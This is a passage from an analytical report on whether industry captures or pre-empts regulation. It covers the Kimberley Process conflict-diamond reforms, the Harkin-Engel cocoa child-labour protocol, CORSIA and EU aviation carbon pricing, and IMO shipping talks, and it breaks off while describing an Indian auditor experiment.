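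The World Diamond Council asked Global Witness to reconsider its withdrawal. The council's president, Eli Izhakoff, admitted that the scheme was imperfect but said nobody could contribute to it from outside. The council pointed out that the Kimberley Process had held up legal exports from Marange for two years and had approved only operations that showed they complied. According to AFP's *Campaign Group Pulls Out of 'Failing' Blood Diamonds Scheme* (2011), the council also counted the suspensions of trade by Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela as evidence that the scheme worked.

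The delay at Marange probably cost Zimbabwe money. The other two examples are weaker, because in both countries people kept mining and smuggling diamonds while official exports were zero.

### Firms, governments and the charge of capture

Gooch mainly blamed governments, which she said "just won't hold each to account". She also accused the industry of avoiding regulation when the scheme began by promising a meaningful system of its own. Nine years later, nobody independently verified its System of Warranties. The warranties' voluntary status gives some support to this allegation of pre-emption. The allegation would be stronger with evidence that governments had been ready to impose legal controls on polished diamonds and dropped the idea because of the industry's offer.

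The clearest record of firms opposing a reform comes from 2006, when campaigners wanted the Kimberley Process to publish a single line of production and trade figures for each country. The World Diamond Council opposed this with American support, arguing that the data were unreliable. Governments had meanwhile refused to hire a professional firm to collect the data, saying that members now had its quality under control. Members settled the dispute over publication at Gaborone that November, so the council delayed the reform but did not stop it.

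The industry also had a direct role in certification in the United States, where a body made up of diamond trade groups issued the government's Kimberley certificates. Global Witness reported that the GAO had called for closer official oversight of this body. Issuing the certificates gave firms an opportunity to weaken the controls, but the GAO's criticism does not show that they did so. Individual dealers broke the rules by trading Ivorian stones, but dealers can evade rules without the industry controlling its regulator.

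More often, firms tolerated failure. Partnership Africa Canada wrote in 2009 that industry leaders largely supported the campaigners' positions but "industry does not lead". Smillie was harsher in 2011, saying that the World Diamond Council had been too quick to compromise and that industry had given most of the coalition's proposals little or lukewarm support. The council did ask governments in 2006 for effective oversight of the trade, shortly before the release of *Blood Diamond*, a Hollywood film about the war in Sierra Leone. Partnership Africa Canada thought the prospect of the film had prompted the industry to act.

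Governments blocked far more. During a review of the scheme in 2006, government members of the drafting committee rejected

- spot checks and third-party audits of diamond traders,
- a requirement to seize illegal shipments instead of returning them to the sender,
- public naming of countries with minor breaches, and
- a small permanent secretariat.

The United States, Israel and the European Commission refused to accept any recommendation that might cost them money. Partnership Africa Canada concluded that the failures had little to do with industry and lay "squarely at the feet of the governments". That judgement is credible because the group had good reason to expose industry obstruction, and did so over the statistics. It also had to revise its forecast of collapse after members at Gaborone accepted all 43 recommendations in the final review, down from 80 in the first draft, and agreed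 on several issues that had divided the committee.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence that the private diamond industry captured the Kimberley Process is weak. The industry's documented resistance to publishing statistics did not last, and governments led the opposition to suspending Zimbabwe.

Zimbabwe's position comes closer to capture. Its state mining company was forming joint ventures with private investors at Marange while its government negotiated the terms on which those ventures could export. The government therefore both regulated and partly owned the mines, and under the consensus rule it could veto any penalty against itself.

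## Failed reform of the Kimberley Process, 2012 to December 2026

The United States became chair of the Kimberley Process in January 2012, a month after Global Witness left, and tried to widen the definition of conflict diamonds beyond stones that finance rebels. By December 2026, members had still not agreed on new wording. The World Diamond Council publicly supported a wider definition at each attempt, so industry resistance does not obviously explain the failure.

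### The American proposal of 2012

Gillian Milovanovic, the American ambassador who chaired the Kimberley Process, wanted the definition of conflict diamonds to include rough diamonds that finance, or are "otherwise directly related to, armed conflict or other situations of violence". The World Diamond Council (WDC) passed a resolution in favor of a wider definition in May 2012, as Golan (2012) reported in *WDC Voices Support for Evolution*. Before the resolution, IMPACT's *World Diamond Council Meeting* had argued that supporting the change would protect the industry's brand, and that India, which cut 92% of the world's diamonds, would have to follow the council to protect its supply. The council's board repeated its support in July, according to Diamond World's *New WDC Board members hold first meeting*.

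Rapaport's *Changing the Definition of Conflict Diamonds* noted that some Asian and African governments resisted. Milovanovic tried to reassure them in a speech in Zimbabwe, *Kimberley Process Chair Remarks at Victoria Falls* (2012). She said certificates would still cover only armed conflict and armed violence, not human rights in general. An independent party would have to verify that the violence was related to diamonds. Members would first help the government solve the problem. If that failed, they would consider limiting certificates, but only for the affected site. Under such a rule, violence by soldiers at Marange could have stopped exports from that site without affecting Zimbabwe's other mines.

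These limits did not win over the opponents. Golan (2012) reported in *KP Annual Meeting Opens, A Change in Conflict Definition is Not Expected* that several members, mainly African, actively opposed any change. Other important countries supported a change mostly for diplomatic reasons, since they thought it would only add costs for their own diamond industries. The World Diamond Council may therefore have taken a position that diamond companies in some of the most important countries did not share.

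The industry was also divided over what to do if governments could not agree. The trade association Jewelers of America, with support from the State Department, proposed a voluntary system for separating diamonds by source. Zimbabwe and Russia could not have vetoed it, but its sponsors had not sought broad support in the trade, and it failed. Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, objected that treating some Kimberley certificates as more legitimate than others would undermine consumer confidence in all diamonds. The council preferred to raise the standard for everyone, even though any single government could block that and some companies could have adopted a voluntary standard at once.

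Members met in Washington in late November and eased restrictions on Zimbabwe's diamonds, but did not reach consensus on the definition (MPR News' *Restrictions on Zimbabwe diamonds eased* (2012)). Milovanovic denied that this was a failure, saying that members who had seen no point in discussing the definition had now agreed to keep discussing it. According to Rapaport's *Can The KP Be Saved?*, members also put the World Diamond Council in charge of the scheme's administrative support for a year from January 2013. This gave the industry a role in a scheme that still had no secretariat, but governments kept control of decisions and barred the support staff from committee work.

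### A definition that covered soldiers

IMPACT, formerly Partnership Africa Canada, left the Kimberley Process in December 2017, six years after Global Witness did. It had concluded that the scheme had lost its legitimacy and gave consumers false confidence.

In 2018 the remaining campaign groups and the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, wrote a joint proposal that Canada submitted on their behalf. According to GJEPC's *WDC Concerned About Pace Of KP Reform* (2018), the proposal covered diamonds that "public security forces" or private armed groups used to enrich themselves through illegal control, bribery, taxation, extortion or dispossession of people. Stones would also have counted as conflict diamonds if anyone had obtained them by using forced labour or the worst kinds of child labour, by widespread and systematic violence, or by breaking international humanitarian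 law. The forced digging at Marange would have met several of these criteria.

Other governments put up "great resistance" at the Brussels plenary that November, according to IPIS, a Belgian research institute. IMPACT's director, Joanne Lebert, criticized the industry too, saying in Amnesty International's *Diamond industry fails to clean up its act* that it should stop treating respect for human rights as "an optional exercise". Her criticism was fair, because companies could have applied the joint proposal's standards to their own purchases without waiting for governments.

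The three-year review ended in New Delhi in November 2019. Stephane Fischler, by then president of the World Diamond Council, told governments that the reform agenda was in their hands alone (World Diamond Council, *WDC President urges governments to act on the important KP reforms*, 2019). Before the meeting, he had called a failure to act "a deliberate decision" to leave gross abuse unaddressed (Mining Weekly, *If stronger scope is not agreed at KP meeting, reform has 'failed'*).

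Governments again failed to agree on a broader definition of conflict diamonds. Rapaport reported that they did endorse the World Diamond Council's updated System of Warranties, which now referred to human rights, labour rights, corruption and money laundering. In 2021 they accepted seven principles for responsible sourcing as best practice. Both documents covered abuses that the definition left out, but the industry still ran the warranties itself, and a country could ignore the principles and keep its right to certify diamonds.

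### The Central African Republic

Rebels took power in the Central African Republic in March 2013, and the Kimberley Process suspended the country's diamond exports that May. Members later allowed monitored exports from approved "green zones" but kept the ban on exports from "red zones". In 2019 they agreed to make importers in the trading centres responsible for verifying where the stones came from, partly to encourage more legal exports. They fully readmitted the country in November 2024 (UK government, *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai*, 2024).

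The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) concluded that embargoes without strong accompanying measures fuel smuggling and violence, citing this case as its example. Campaigners usually ask for tougher penalties, so this criticism is more credible coming from them than from an exporter. News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026) still describes illicit diamonds as funding armed groups in the country.

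As in Côte d'Ivoire, a ban on official exports did not stop the smuggling. A wider definition would not have solved this problem, because the existing one already covered rebel diamonds.

### Russian diamonds

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the definition of conflict diamonds much harder to change. Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds, according to the EU spokesperson's statement on the 2025 plenary. The revenue could help pay for a war against another member of the scheme, but Russian diamonds kept their certificates because the definition covers only diamonds that finance rebel groups.

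Russia could also veto any change. After the 2024 plenary, the UK government accused Russia of having "again abused the rules around consensus" to stop members from discussing what the war in Ukraine meant for the diamond trade.

Western governments therefore acted outside the scheme. The G7 countries agreed in December 2023 to ban Russian diamonds, and the European Union's ban began in January 2024. That March, the G7 and the EU began extending the restrictions to Russian stones cut in other countries. Kimberley certificates were of limited use in enforcing the bans because they do not cover polished stones or identify the origin of each stone in a mixed parcel. Importers had to find other evidence of their diamonds' origin.

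The bans resemble the national laws that Global Witness had asked for in 2011, and Russia could not veto them. But they bind only the countries that adopted them, and Russia can still export certified diamonds to the scheme's other members.

### Two accounts of Dubai

The African Diamond Producers Association made the next proposal in May 2025. The World Diamond Council's president, Feriel Zerouki, told members that they were "almost at the finish line" (Diamond World's *Kimberley Process Edges Closer to Expanding Definition of Conflict Diamonds*). Campaigners saw no breakthrough (Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the "Breakthrough"*).

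The package that reached the Dubai plenary in November would have added militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state actors to the definition of conflict diamonds. It would also have extended the scheme to cover armed conflict and systematic or widespread violence (Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*). It left out the public security forces that the council had been willing to include in 2018.

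Five days of talks ended without an agreement. The council complained that a "small number" of participants had blocked the reform and chosen "politics over people". In its view, they wanted the scheme to judge the actions of states, which the scheme could not do because it was not a political or security body. The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, expressed a similar view in *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (2025). He counted 30 participants in favor and said that only four at the ministerial meeting had been unwilling.

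JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) identifies the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine as the opponents of the text. They rejected it because it did not cover violence by state actors. African producers replied that covering such violence would infringe their sovereignty. The Civil Society Coalition therefore refused to blame one side, saying that "vetoes came from all sides". Western governments blocked the narrower text, and governments that rejected any mention of state forces made the broader one impossible.

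The size of the opposition depends on whether one counts participants or countries. Bin Sulayem's 30 supporters were half of the scheme's 60 participants. The six opponents in JCK's account represent 32 countries, because the European Union counts as one participant but represents 27. Two of the six may not have spoken at the ministerial meeting, which would explain why bin Sulayem counted only four.

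The table below shows how each wording would apply to four kinds of case. The answers are inferences from the texts, because members never put any of the proposals into practice.

| Wording | Rebels selling diamonds | Criminal gangs at a mine | Soldiers at a mine | A government's war elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing definition | Yes | No | No | No |
| US proposal, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
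| Industry, campaigners and Canada, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Package at Dubai, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU position, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

JCK reports that many people involved thought the European Union had insisted on covering state actors in order to target Russia. Hans Merket, an IPIS researcher who belongs to the Civil Society Coalition, said the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. If he is right, no text could have passed, because Russia would presumably have vetoed any definition that covered its diamonds. But the demand to cover state forces was older than the war in Ukraine. Campaigners had made it over Marange, and Canada had sponsored it in 2018.

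The consensus rule prevented even routine decisions. Israel had blocked Qatar's bid to chair the scheme in 2026, and South Africa objected to the Emirates chairing for another year, so the plenary ended with no chair for the following year. Members also could not agree on a final communiqué.

### "A decision on two words"

Zerouki expected the definition to wait until the next review cycle, which starts in 2028. Her successor, Ronnie VanderLinden, wanted to settle it sooner. In his first speech to members, in Mumbai in May 2026, he urged them to "finish the job" (JCK's *WDC President*).

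India eventually took the chair for 2026 and opened the plenary in New Delhi on 30 November. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reported that VanderLinden told delegates they did not need another review, only "a decision on two words". The article does not identify the words, but they were most likely "state actors", since the Dubai talks had broken down over them. The four areas for improvement listed by India's commerce secretary did not include the definition. They were statistics, governance, communication with consumers and digital certificates (Prokerala's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026)).

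The meeting was due to end on 4 December. No outcome had been published by that day.

### Why the industry asked for more

By 2026, the diamond trade had good commercial reasons to worry about its image. World trade in rough diamonds fell from $77.8 billion in 2008 to $50.9 billion in 2025, according to India's commerce secretary (Asianet Newsable, 2026). These totals probably count many stones more than once, so prices are a better measure of the slump. De Beers received an average of $97 a carat in the first nine months of 2026, 37% less than a year earlier (The Rio Times, *Botswana, France Sign Natural Diamond Pledge*, 2026).

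Laboratory-grown diamonds add to the pressure, since their sellers can tell customers that the stones never came from a mine controlled by an army or rebel group. IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* criticised governments in 2019 for having no answer to advertising that presented synthetic stones as ethically superior. VanderLinden made this connection at Mumbai when he told members that "we are here to support confidence in natural diamonds". *Diamond industry must unite behind natural stones, says World Diamond Council president* (Dludla, 2026) also reports his warning about shifting consumer sentiment.

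The council first asked for a wider definition in 2012, before the recent slump, so the slump cannot explain that request. It may explain why VanderLinden would not wait until 2028. The older motive seems to be protecting the reputation that all diamonds share, which was also why the industry first wanted a certificate. As the council's president, Asscher (2022) made a version of this argument in *Address to ECOSOC Meeting*. He feared a "two-tier" industry, in which some producers met consumers' expectations and gained market share while the rest lost customers. A stricter government certificate would bring all producers up to the same standard.

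A more cynical explanation is that the council could safely ask for strict rules because it knew governments would refuse. Its opposition to the separate warranty system in 2012 fits this, since the trade could have adopted that reform by itself. But the council worked on the text for three years and accepted African producers' wording. It would have had little reason to compromise if it had wanted only the credit for asking, which suggests that it wanted an agreement in 2025.

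The compromise also suited the trade. Members of the African Diamond Producers Association mine about 60% of the world's rough diamonds, and Russia mines most of the rest. A definition that covered state forces could have threatened supplies from any of these countries whose army or police committed abuses, while one limited to militias and criminals would have affected far fewer diamonds. In 2018 the industry asked for wider rules than most governments would accept, but by 2025 it wanted narrower rules than Western governments demanded.

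By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is weak evidence of capture. The council dropped a stricter clause, but that clause had never come close to consensus, and African governments had their own reasons to oppose it. The record fits better with an industry that wanted a more credible certificate, as long as the certificate did not put its main suppliers at risk.

### What 99.8% measures

The Kimberley Process covers 99.8% of the world's production of rough diamonds, according to News India Times. That figure is the share produced in member countries, not the share that is free of conflict or accurately certified. The diamonds that went missing in Zimbabwe in 2008 would still have counted towards the scheme's coverage, because Zimbabwe was a member.

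Coverage is also a poor measure of how well members apply the rules. The Civil Society Coalition complained in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that others had not submitted annual reports. It called many of the visits that did take place "tick-box" exercises.

Asscher said that conflict diamonds fell from 4% of output to less than 0.2% within five years of the scheme's launch, which is a different claim from the coverage figure but easy to confuse with it. He offered the drop as proof that the scheme had worked, though he acknowledged that its success "depends on your terms of reference".

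Most of that fall probably came from the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, before the scheme began. By De Beers's estimate for 1999, which is close to Asscher's starting figure, that left only conflict diamonds from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about 0.5% of world output, for certification to reduce.

The scheme may still have helped prevent wars, because rebels who expect trouble selling diamonds have less to gain from seizing a mine. In 2012, Milovanovic credited the scheme with reducing the conflicts it was created to address. The African Diamond Producers Association's director told JCK in 2025 that there were fewer rebel movements than 20 years before, but any decline could have causes unrelated to diamonds.

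A better test would compare places where rebels can dig diamonds by hand with similar places without diamonds, before and after 2003. If certification reduced conflict, violence should have fallen more in the diamond areas. But some of that difference might be due to the UN ban on UNITA's diamonds and De Beers's decision to stop buying most Angolan stones, which both came before the first certificates.

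## Voluntary schemes in place of stricter law in cocoa and aviation, 2001 to 2026

Chocolate companies wanted to avoid a law, whereas the diamond industry had asked governments for one and offered them a draft. In 2001 the chocolate companies signed a voluntary agreement on child labour with the American legislators who were threatening to act, and the legislation went no further. Airlines have been spared a European Union carbon charge on long-haul flights since 2012, when the EU suspended it while governments negotiated a global scheme, which turned out much milder. In both cases a voluntary or milder scheme seems to have pre-empted stricter law, but the companies' part in this is much clearer in cocoa than in aviation.

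### A label for chocolate

In June 2001 Knight-Ridder newspapers reported that children were working as slaves on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire. The country supplied 43% of the world's cocoa from more than 600,000 small farms, and no company or government agency was monitoring them for slavery. Eliot Engel, a congressman from New York, proposed that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spend $250,000 developing a label for chocolate made without child slave labour. In the debate, Henry Bonilla objected that the money would have to come from other work such as blood safety, but the House passed the amendment on 28 June by 291 votes to 115 (Congressional Record, 2001).

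The amendment set the money aside for food labelling in general. It did not mention cocoa or slavery and put no duty on any company, so it was much less than a labelling law. The more serious threat came from the Senate, where Tom Harkin and Herb Kohl gave notice that they might propose a measure as early as September.

Harkin (2002), in *Ending the Worst Forms of Child Labor and Forced Labor*, described the bargaining that followed. He called the major companies to a meeting in early July and told them that "to avoid Senate legislation" they had to commit to a timetable for ending the worst forms of child labour, and persuade unions, campaign groups and others to join them as full partners. Here a legislator described the exchange himself, whereas scholars usually have to infer pre-emption from its timing.

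Two industry associations signed the Harkin-Engel Protocol on 19 September 2001. The heads of eight companies, including Hershey, Mars and Nestlé's American chocolate business, pledged their personal support, and European trade associations endorsed it. The industry promised a foundation to pay for projects in cocoa-growing countries and a binding agreement on independent monitoring. It also promised to have in place, by 1 July 2005, "voluntary, industry-wide standards of public certification" for cocoa grown without the worst forms of child labour.

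The Protocol had a wider scope than the House measure. It used the definition in an International Labour Organization convention, which includes hazardous work as well as slavery, and it applied to cocoa sold anywhere. But it required no product labels and set no penalty for missed deadlines. Harkin hoped companies would add a label voluntarily once they could certify their cocoa. He cited a poll in which 77% of Americans said they would probably look for one. That result also suggests why companies might hesitate, since a brand without the label could have lost customers.

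### Three missed deadlines

By July 2005 the industry had only a pilot scheme in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production*. Harkin, Engel and the industry issued a joint statement with a new target of covering half of the two countries' cocoa-growing areas within three years. The industry missed that deadline as well, and then aimed to have independently verified certification across both countries by the end of 2010. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oversight of public and private initiatives* quotes a report that called the Protocol "a catalyst for action" but found the industry still far from this target.

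The industry had also begun to use the word "certification" for a model that only described what governments were doing to survey labour abuses across whole regions and countries. The International Labor Rights Forum, a campaign group, pointed out that a certification system needs a standard, a way to verify that a product meets it, a mark, and audits of how companies use the mark. A manufacturer could not use the industry's model to find out whether children had harvested a particular shipment of beans, whereas even a Kimberley certificate covers a single parcel of diamonds.

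In September 2010 the industry and the governments involved agreed on the *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol*, which aimed to reduce the worst forms of child labour in the two countries' cocoa sectors by 70% by 2020. The Protocol had aimed to eliminate them everywhere. One advantage of the new target was that researchers could test it with a survey, without relying on the industry's own certificates. The industry pledged $7 million, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2010) provided $10 million. Engel had put American spending on chocolate at $13 billion a year, so the industry's pledge equalled about 0.05% of one year's American sales.

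Harkin and Engel could have returned to legislation in 2005, but they endorsed a new deadline instead. AI developers signed their commitments in 2026 while a bill was pending. If firms sign commitments to pre-empt a law, they have less reason to keep them once the bill has failed.

### What the survey found

The US Labor Department paid NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to measure child labour in the cocoa-growing areas of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. For *Assessing child labor in West Africa cocoa farming*, NORC questioned 2,809 heads of household and 5,552 children during the 2018–19 harvest, and ran hundreds of group surveys in schools and elsewhere. Slightly over half of the children in farming households worked in cocoa in Ghana, and more than a third did in Côte d'Ivoire.

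The International Cocoa Initiative's *Technical summary of 2018/9 NORC Survey* puts the number of children in cocoa-related child labour at 1.56 million, with 790,000 in Côte d'Ivoire and 770,000 in Ghana. About 95%, or 1.48 million, did hazardous work, such as carrying heavy loads or using sharp tools.

Child labour became more common after the Protocol's second deadline. Among farming households in the cocoa areas, the share of children in child labour rose from 31% in 2008 to 45% in 2019, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *chocolate industry still relies on more than a million child workers*. With the same total number of children, a 70% cut in child labour would have lowered the share from 31% to about 9%.

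The industry's projects may still have achieved something. NORC's *Increase in hazardous child labor in cocoa production* (2020) reports that hazardous work rose by 13 percentage points over the decade, while cocoa production in the two countries grew by 62%. More cocoa needs more labour, so the increase might have been larger without the projects. NORC also found no rise between 2013–14 and 2018–19, and thought recent efforts to reduce hazardous work might be succeeding. The survey is even weaker evidence about slavery, the subject of the House vote, because most of the children it counted were doing dangerous work in farming households.

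Both producing countries' governments disputed NORC's method before it published, and the study came out in October 2020 instead of that summer. Reuters had seen a draft that put the number of children at more than 2 million. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Child labour increases over the decade on cocoa farms* reports that a spokesman for Cocobod, Ghana's cocoa regulator, said the methodology was wrong and objected to how the researchers had framed some questions. Campaigners claimed that the targets had been watered down, which NORC denied, according to Confectionery Production's *NORC study on child labour in Ghana and Ivory Coast cocoa production*.

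An independent expert review found a fault in how researchers had weighted earlier estimates of the number of children, so NORC warned against comparing its totals with those of previous surveys. This weakens any claim about how many more children were working, but NORC still reported a rise in the share of children doing hazardous work.

### Whether a law would have done better

The companies can fairly reply that the label might never have existed. Only the House had voted for it, and the FDA had objected that the goal was unrealistic. The $250,000 budget was about 40 cents for each cocoa farm in Côte d'Ivoire, too little to pay for inspections.

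The United States already had a stricter law, which banned imports made with forced labour. Congress had specified in the 1998 budget that this included forced child labour. According to the Congressional Record, Engel complained in July 2001 that the government was not enforcing the ban. Customs officials had begun to investigate Ivorian cocoa but had not issued an order to detain it. The government could have failed to enforce a new labelling law too.

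This defence is good for 2001 but weaker for the years after 2005. By then legislators knew that the industry had missed its main deadline. They could have asked for a stricter law with a realistic budget, but the Protocol repeatedly gave them a reason to wait.

Binding rules came much later. The American import ban exempted goods, such as cocoa, that the country could not produce in sufficient quantity, until Congress removed the exemption in 2016. In 2023 the European Union adopted a deforestation regulation that covers cocoa and requires growers to have obeyed local labour law, but it postponed the start in 2024 and again in 2025. In 2024 it also adopted a ban on all products made with forced labour, which will apply from December 2027.

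### How the EU stopped the clock on aviation

The European Union had already passed the law that airlines wanted to avoid. In its emissions trading system, companies surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of allowances. In 2008 the EU decided to include all flights to and from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

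The United States and China strongly opposed this, and in 2012 the EU "stopped the clock" by charging only for flights within the area. The EU said the pause was meant to support talks at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* (2026). In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

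Airlines have supported CORSIA and used it to argue against the European charge. IATA, the main international airline association, called the scheme a landmark and asked governments to reinforce it in its release *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026). The Association of Asia Pacific Airlines warned in July 2026 that a regional extension of the EU's system could undermine the global one, according to TTR Weekly's *AAPA statement on emissions trading system* (2026).

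This is a looser form of pre-emption than in cocoa. CORSIA has given airlines a respectable reason to ask the EU not to resume the charge, but it cannot have caused the EU's retreat, which came four years before the scheme existed and followed pressure from other governments.

### What one airline owes

CORSIA's baseline is 85% of emissions in 2019. Airlines do not pay for emissions below it, and they have to retire their first credits for the excess in 2028, sixteen years after the EU stopped the clock. Until 2032 ICAO calculates the excess for all airlines together and applies the same percentage to each of them:

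credits owed = airline's emissions × (all airlines' emissions − baseline) ÷ all airlines' emissions

Suppose the flights under the scheme emitted 600 million tonnes in 2019. The baseline is then 510 million. If emissions grow to 660 million, the excess is 150 million, or 22.7% of the total. An airline whose emissions grew at the same rate, from 10 million tonnes to 11 million, must buy credits for 22.7% of the 11 million, or 2.5 million tonnes.

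The formula gives an individual airline little reason to emit less. If our airline's emissions had grown to 15 million tonnes, 6.5 million above 85% of its own 2019 level, it would owe credits for only 3.4 million. If it had cut them to that 85% level, 8.5 million tonnes, it would still owe credits for 1.9 million. Each tonne it avoids reduces what it owes by less than a quarter of a credit, compared with a whole allowance in the European system.

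The total bills differ even more. If credits cost €20 and allowances cost €80 (prices invented for the example), the airline would pay €50 million for 11 million tonnes under CORSIA. It would pay €880 million under the European system, if that system covered all the same flights and gave no allowances away.

A credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere, such as a wind farm or a protected forest, has avoided or removed. ICAO decides which crediting programmes qualify. Airlines buy the credits and cancel them so nobody can use them again, as Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms* (2026) explains.

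The quality of a credit depends on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. If investors would have built the wind farm anyway, the credit offsets nothing. If half of our airline's credits were like that, it would be offsetting about 11% of its emissions instead of 23%. European allowances avoid this problem because the EU fixes their total number in advance, so each allowance one airline uses leaves fewer for everybody else.

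### The Commission's review of 2026

The EU suspended its charge without repealing the law. The law required the European Commission to assess CORSIA's "environmental integrity" by 1 July 2026, and to judge whether ICAO had strengthened the scheme enough for the EU's climate commitments. If ICAO had not, the Commission had to propose charging for international flights again.

On 17 July the Commission proposed doing so for some of them. From 2029 to the end of 2032, airlines would pay for emissions from flights between the European Economic Area and airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, when those flights depart from the Area. That range includes Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the large hubs of the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan. Airlines would not pay twice for the same emissions. The European Parliament and member governments still have to agree.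 ICAO, IATA and the American airlines' association all oppose the plan, but Asian airlines welcomed the decision to leave out the longest routes.

The limit of 5,000 km was a political compromise. Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026) reports that officials told the Financial Times the Commission had first planned to charge for every departing flight. The Commission's transport, industry and trade departments resisted because they worried about European airlines' competitiveness and retaliation by other countries. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, estimates that 47% of European aviation's emissions would stay outside the system, which would mean about €4.2 billion in lost revenue. Its aviation director blames pressure from airlines, but the officials put at least as much weight on fear of the United States and China.

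That fear also supports the case for CORSIA. The EU has no power to charge for a flight from Tokyo to Los Angeles, and it could not keep its charge even on flights from Paris to New York. A global scheme can cover both. CORSIA was voluntary until the end of 2026 and becomes mandatory in 2027, with exemptions for some states, such as the least developed countries. If other governments would have forced the EU to withdraw its own law, a weak global price on flights may be better than none.

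CORSIA's global reach is a reason to have the scheme, but it does not justify suspending the European charge. The Commission's proposal would run the two schemes side by side. The review clause also gave the EU an advantage Congress lacked with cocoa, because the stricter law was still in place when the milder scheme proved disappointing.

### The shipping carbon price

Shipping companies had more to gain from a strict global rule, and their main association asked governments to adopt one. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, approved a "net-zero framework" that included a carbon price. They drafted the framework as an amendment to MARPOL, the convention that had required segregated ballast tanks. The framework would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85% of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews'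 *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

The framework set two targets for the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of fuel energy, both tightening between 2028 and 2035. An owner whose ship missed either target would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which one it missed. The money would go to a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. Unlike CORSIA, the framework tied each payment to the ship's own performance.

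Governments were due to adopt the framework in October 2025, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia very narrowly won a vote to postpone the decision. The American government called the price a global carbon tax. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that when talks resumed in London in the spring of 2026, the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia still supported the framework, while a group of similar size wanted to reopen it.

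The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was vital for governments to adopt a comprehensive global framework as soon as possible. It warned that uncertainty could delay investment in new fuels and technologies. Owners also had reason to want the same rule for every competitor, and they could still face a carbon price without a global agreement because the EU had included shipping in its own carbon market from 2024.

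Their support had limits. In MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026), the chamber's secretary general said that many governments would not adopt a framework without further adjustments, and he suggested ways forward. He wanted a global rule but did not insist on the 2025 text. The US State Department also named Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's ships, among the countries that wanted to examine alternatives.

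In December 2026 the IMO's members approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes. A single target would at first replace the two levels and later split into two, but the text doesn't give the date of the split or the new figures. Companies that missed the target could invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund. Because those investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing the target. Measures would start in 2029 at the earliest.

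The idea for the investment option came from a group of countries that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq, whose state companies sell oil. If an industry shaped this text, it was more likely the oil industry than the shipping industry, which would pay the carbon price. A delegate told Carbon Brief that investors would choose profitable projects and that small island states would be the last to benefit. Those states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and had accepted the framework as a compromise. Governments will discuss the new text in April 2027, and Tonga has warned that they may be unable to settle their remaining differences then.

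## Tests of auditors, binding enforcement and large samples of agreements, 2009 to 2022

Tankers, chemicals, diamonds, cocoa and flights differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which part of a scheme made it fail. An experiment on factory auditors in India comes closer to showing this, because it changed how auditors got their work and pay while the pollution rules stayed the same. Two safety schemes for clothing factories in Bangladesh allow a rougher test of the effect of legally binding duties. Researchers have also reviewed dozens of treaties and voluntary schemes together, though their samples are of limited use for studying industry support.

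### Auditors whom the polluters paid

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. To guard against collusion, the rules barred an audit firm from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

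Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that these safeguards achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry had asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing partly that the regulator did not follow them up, but lost.

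With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues changed the system at 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for 2009 and 2010. They chose the 233 at random, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whatever the report said.
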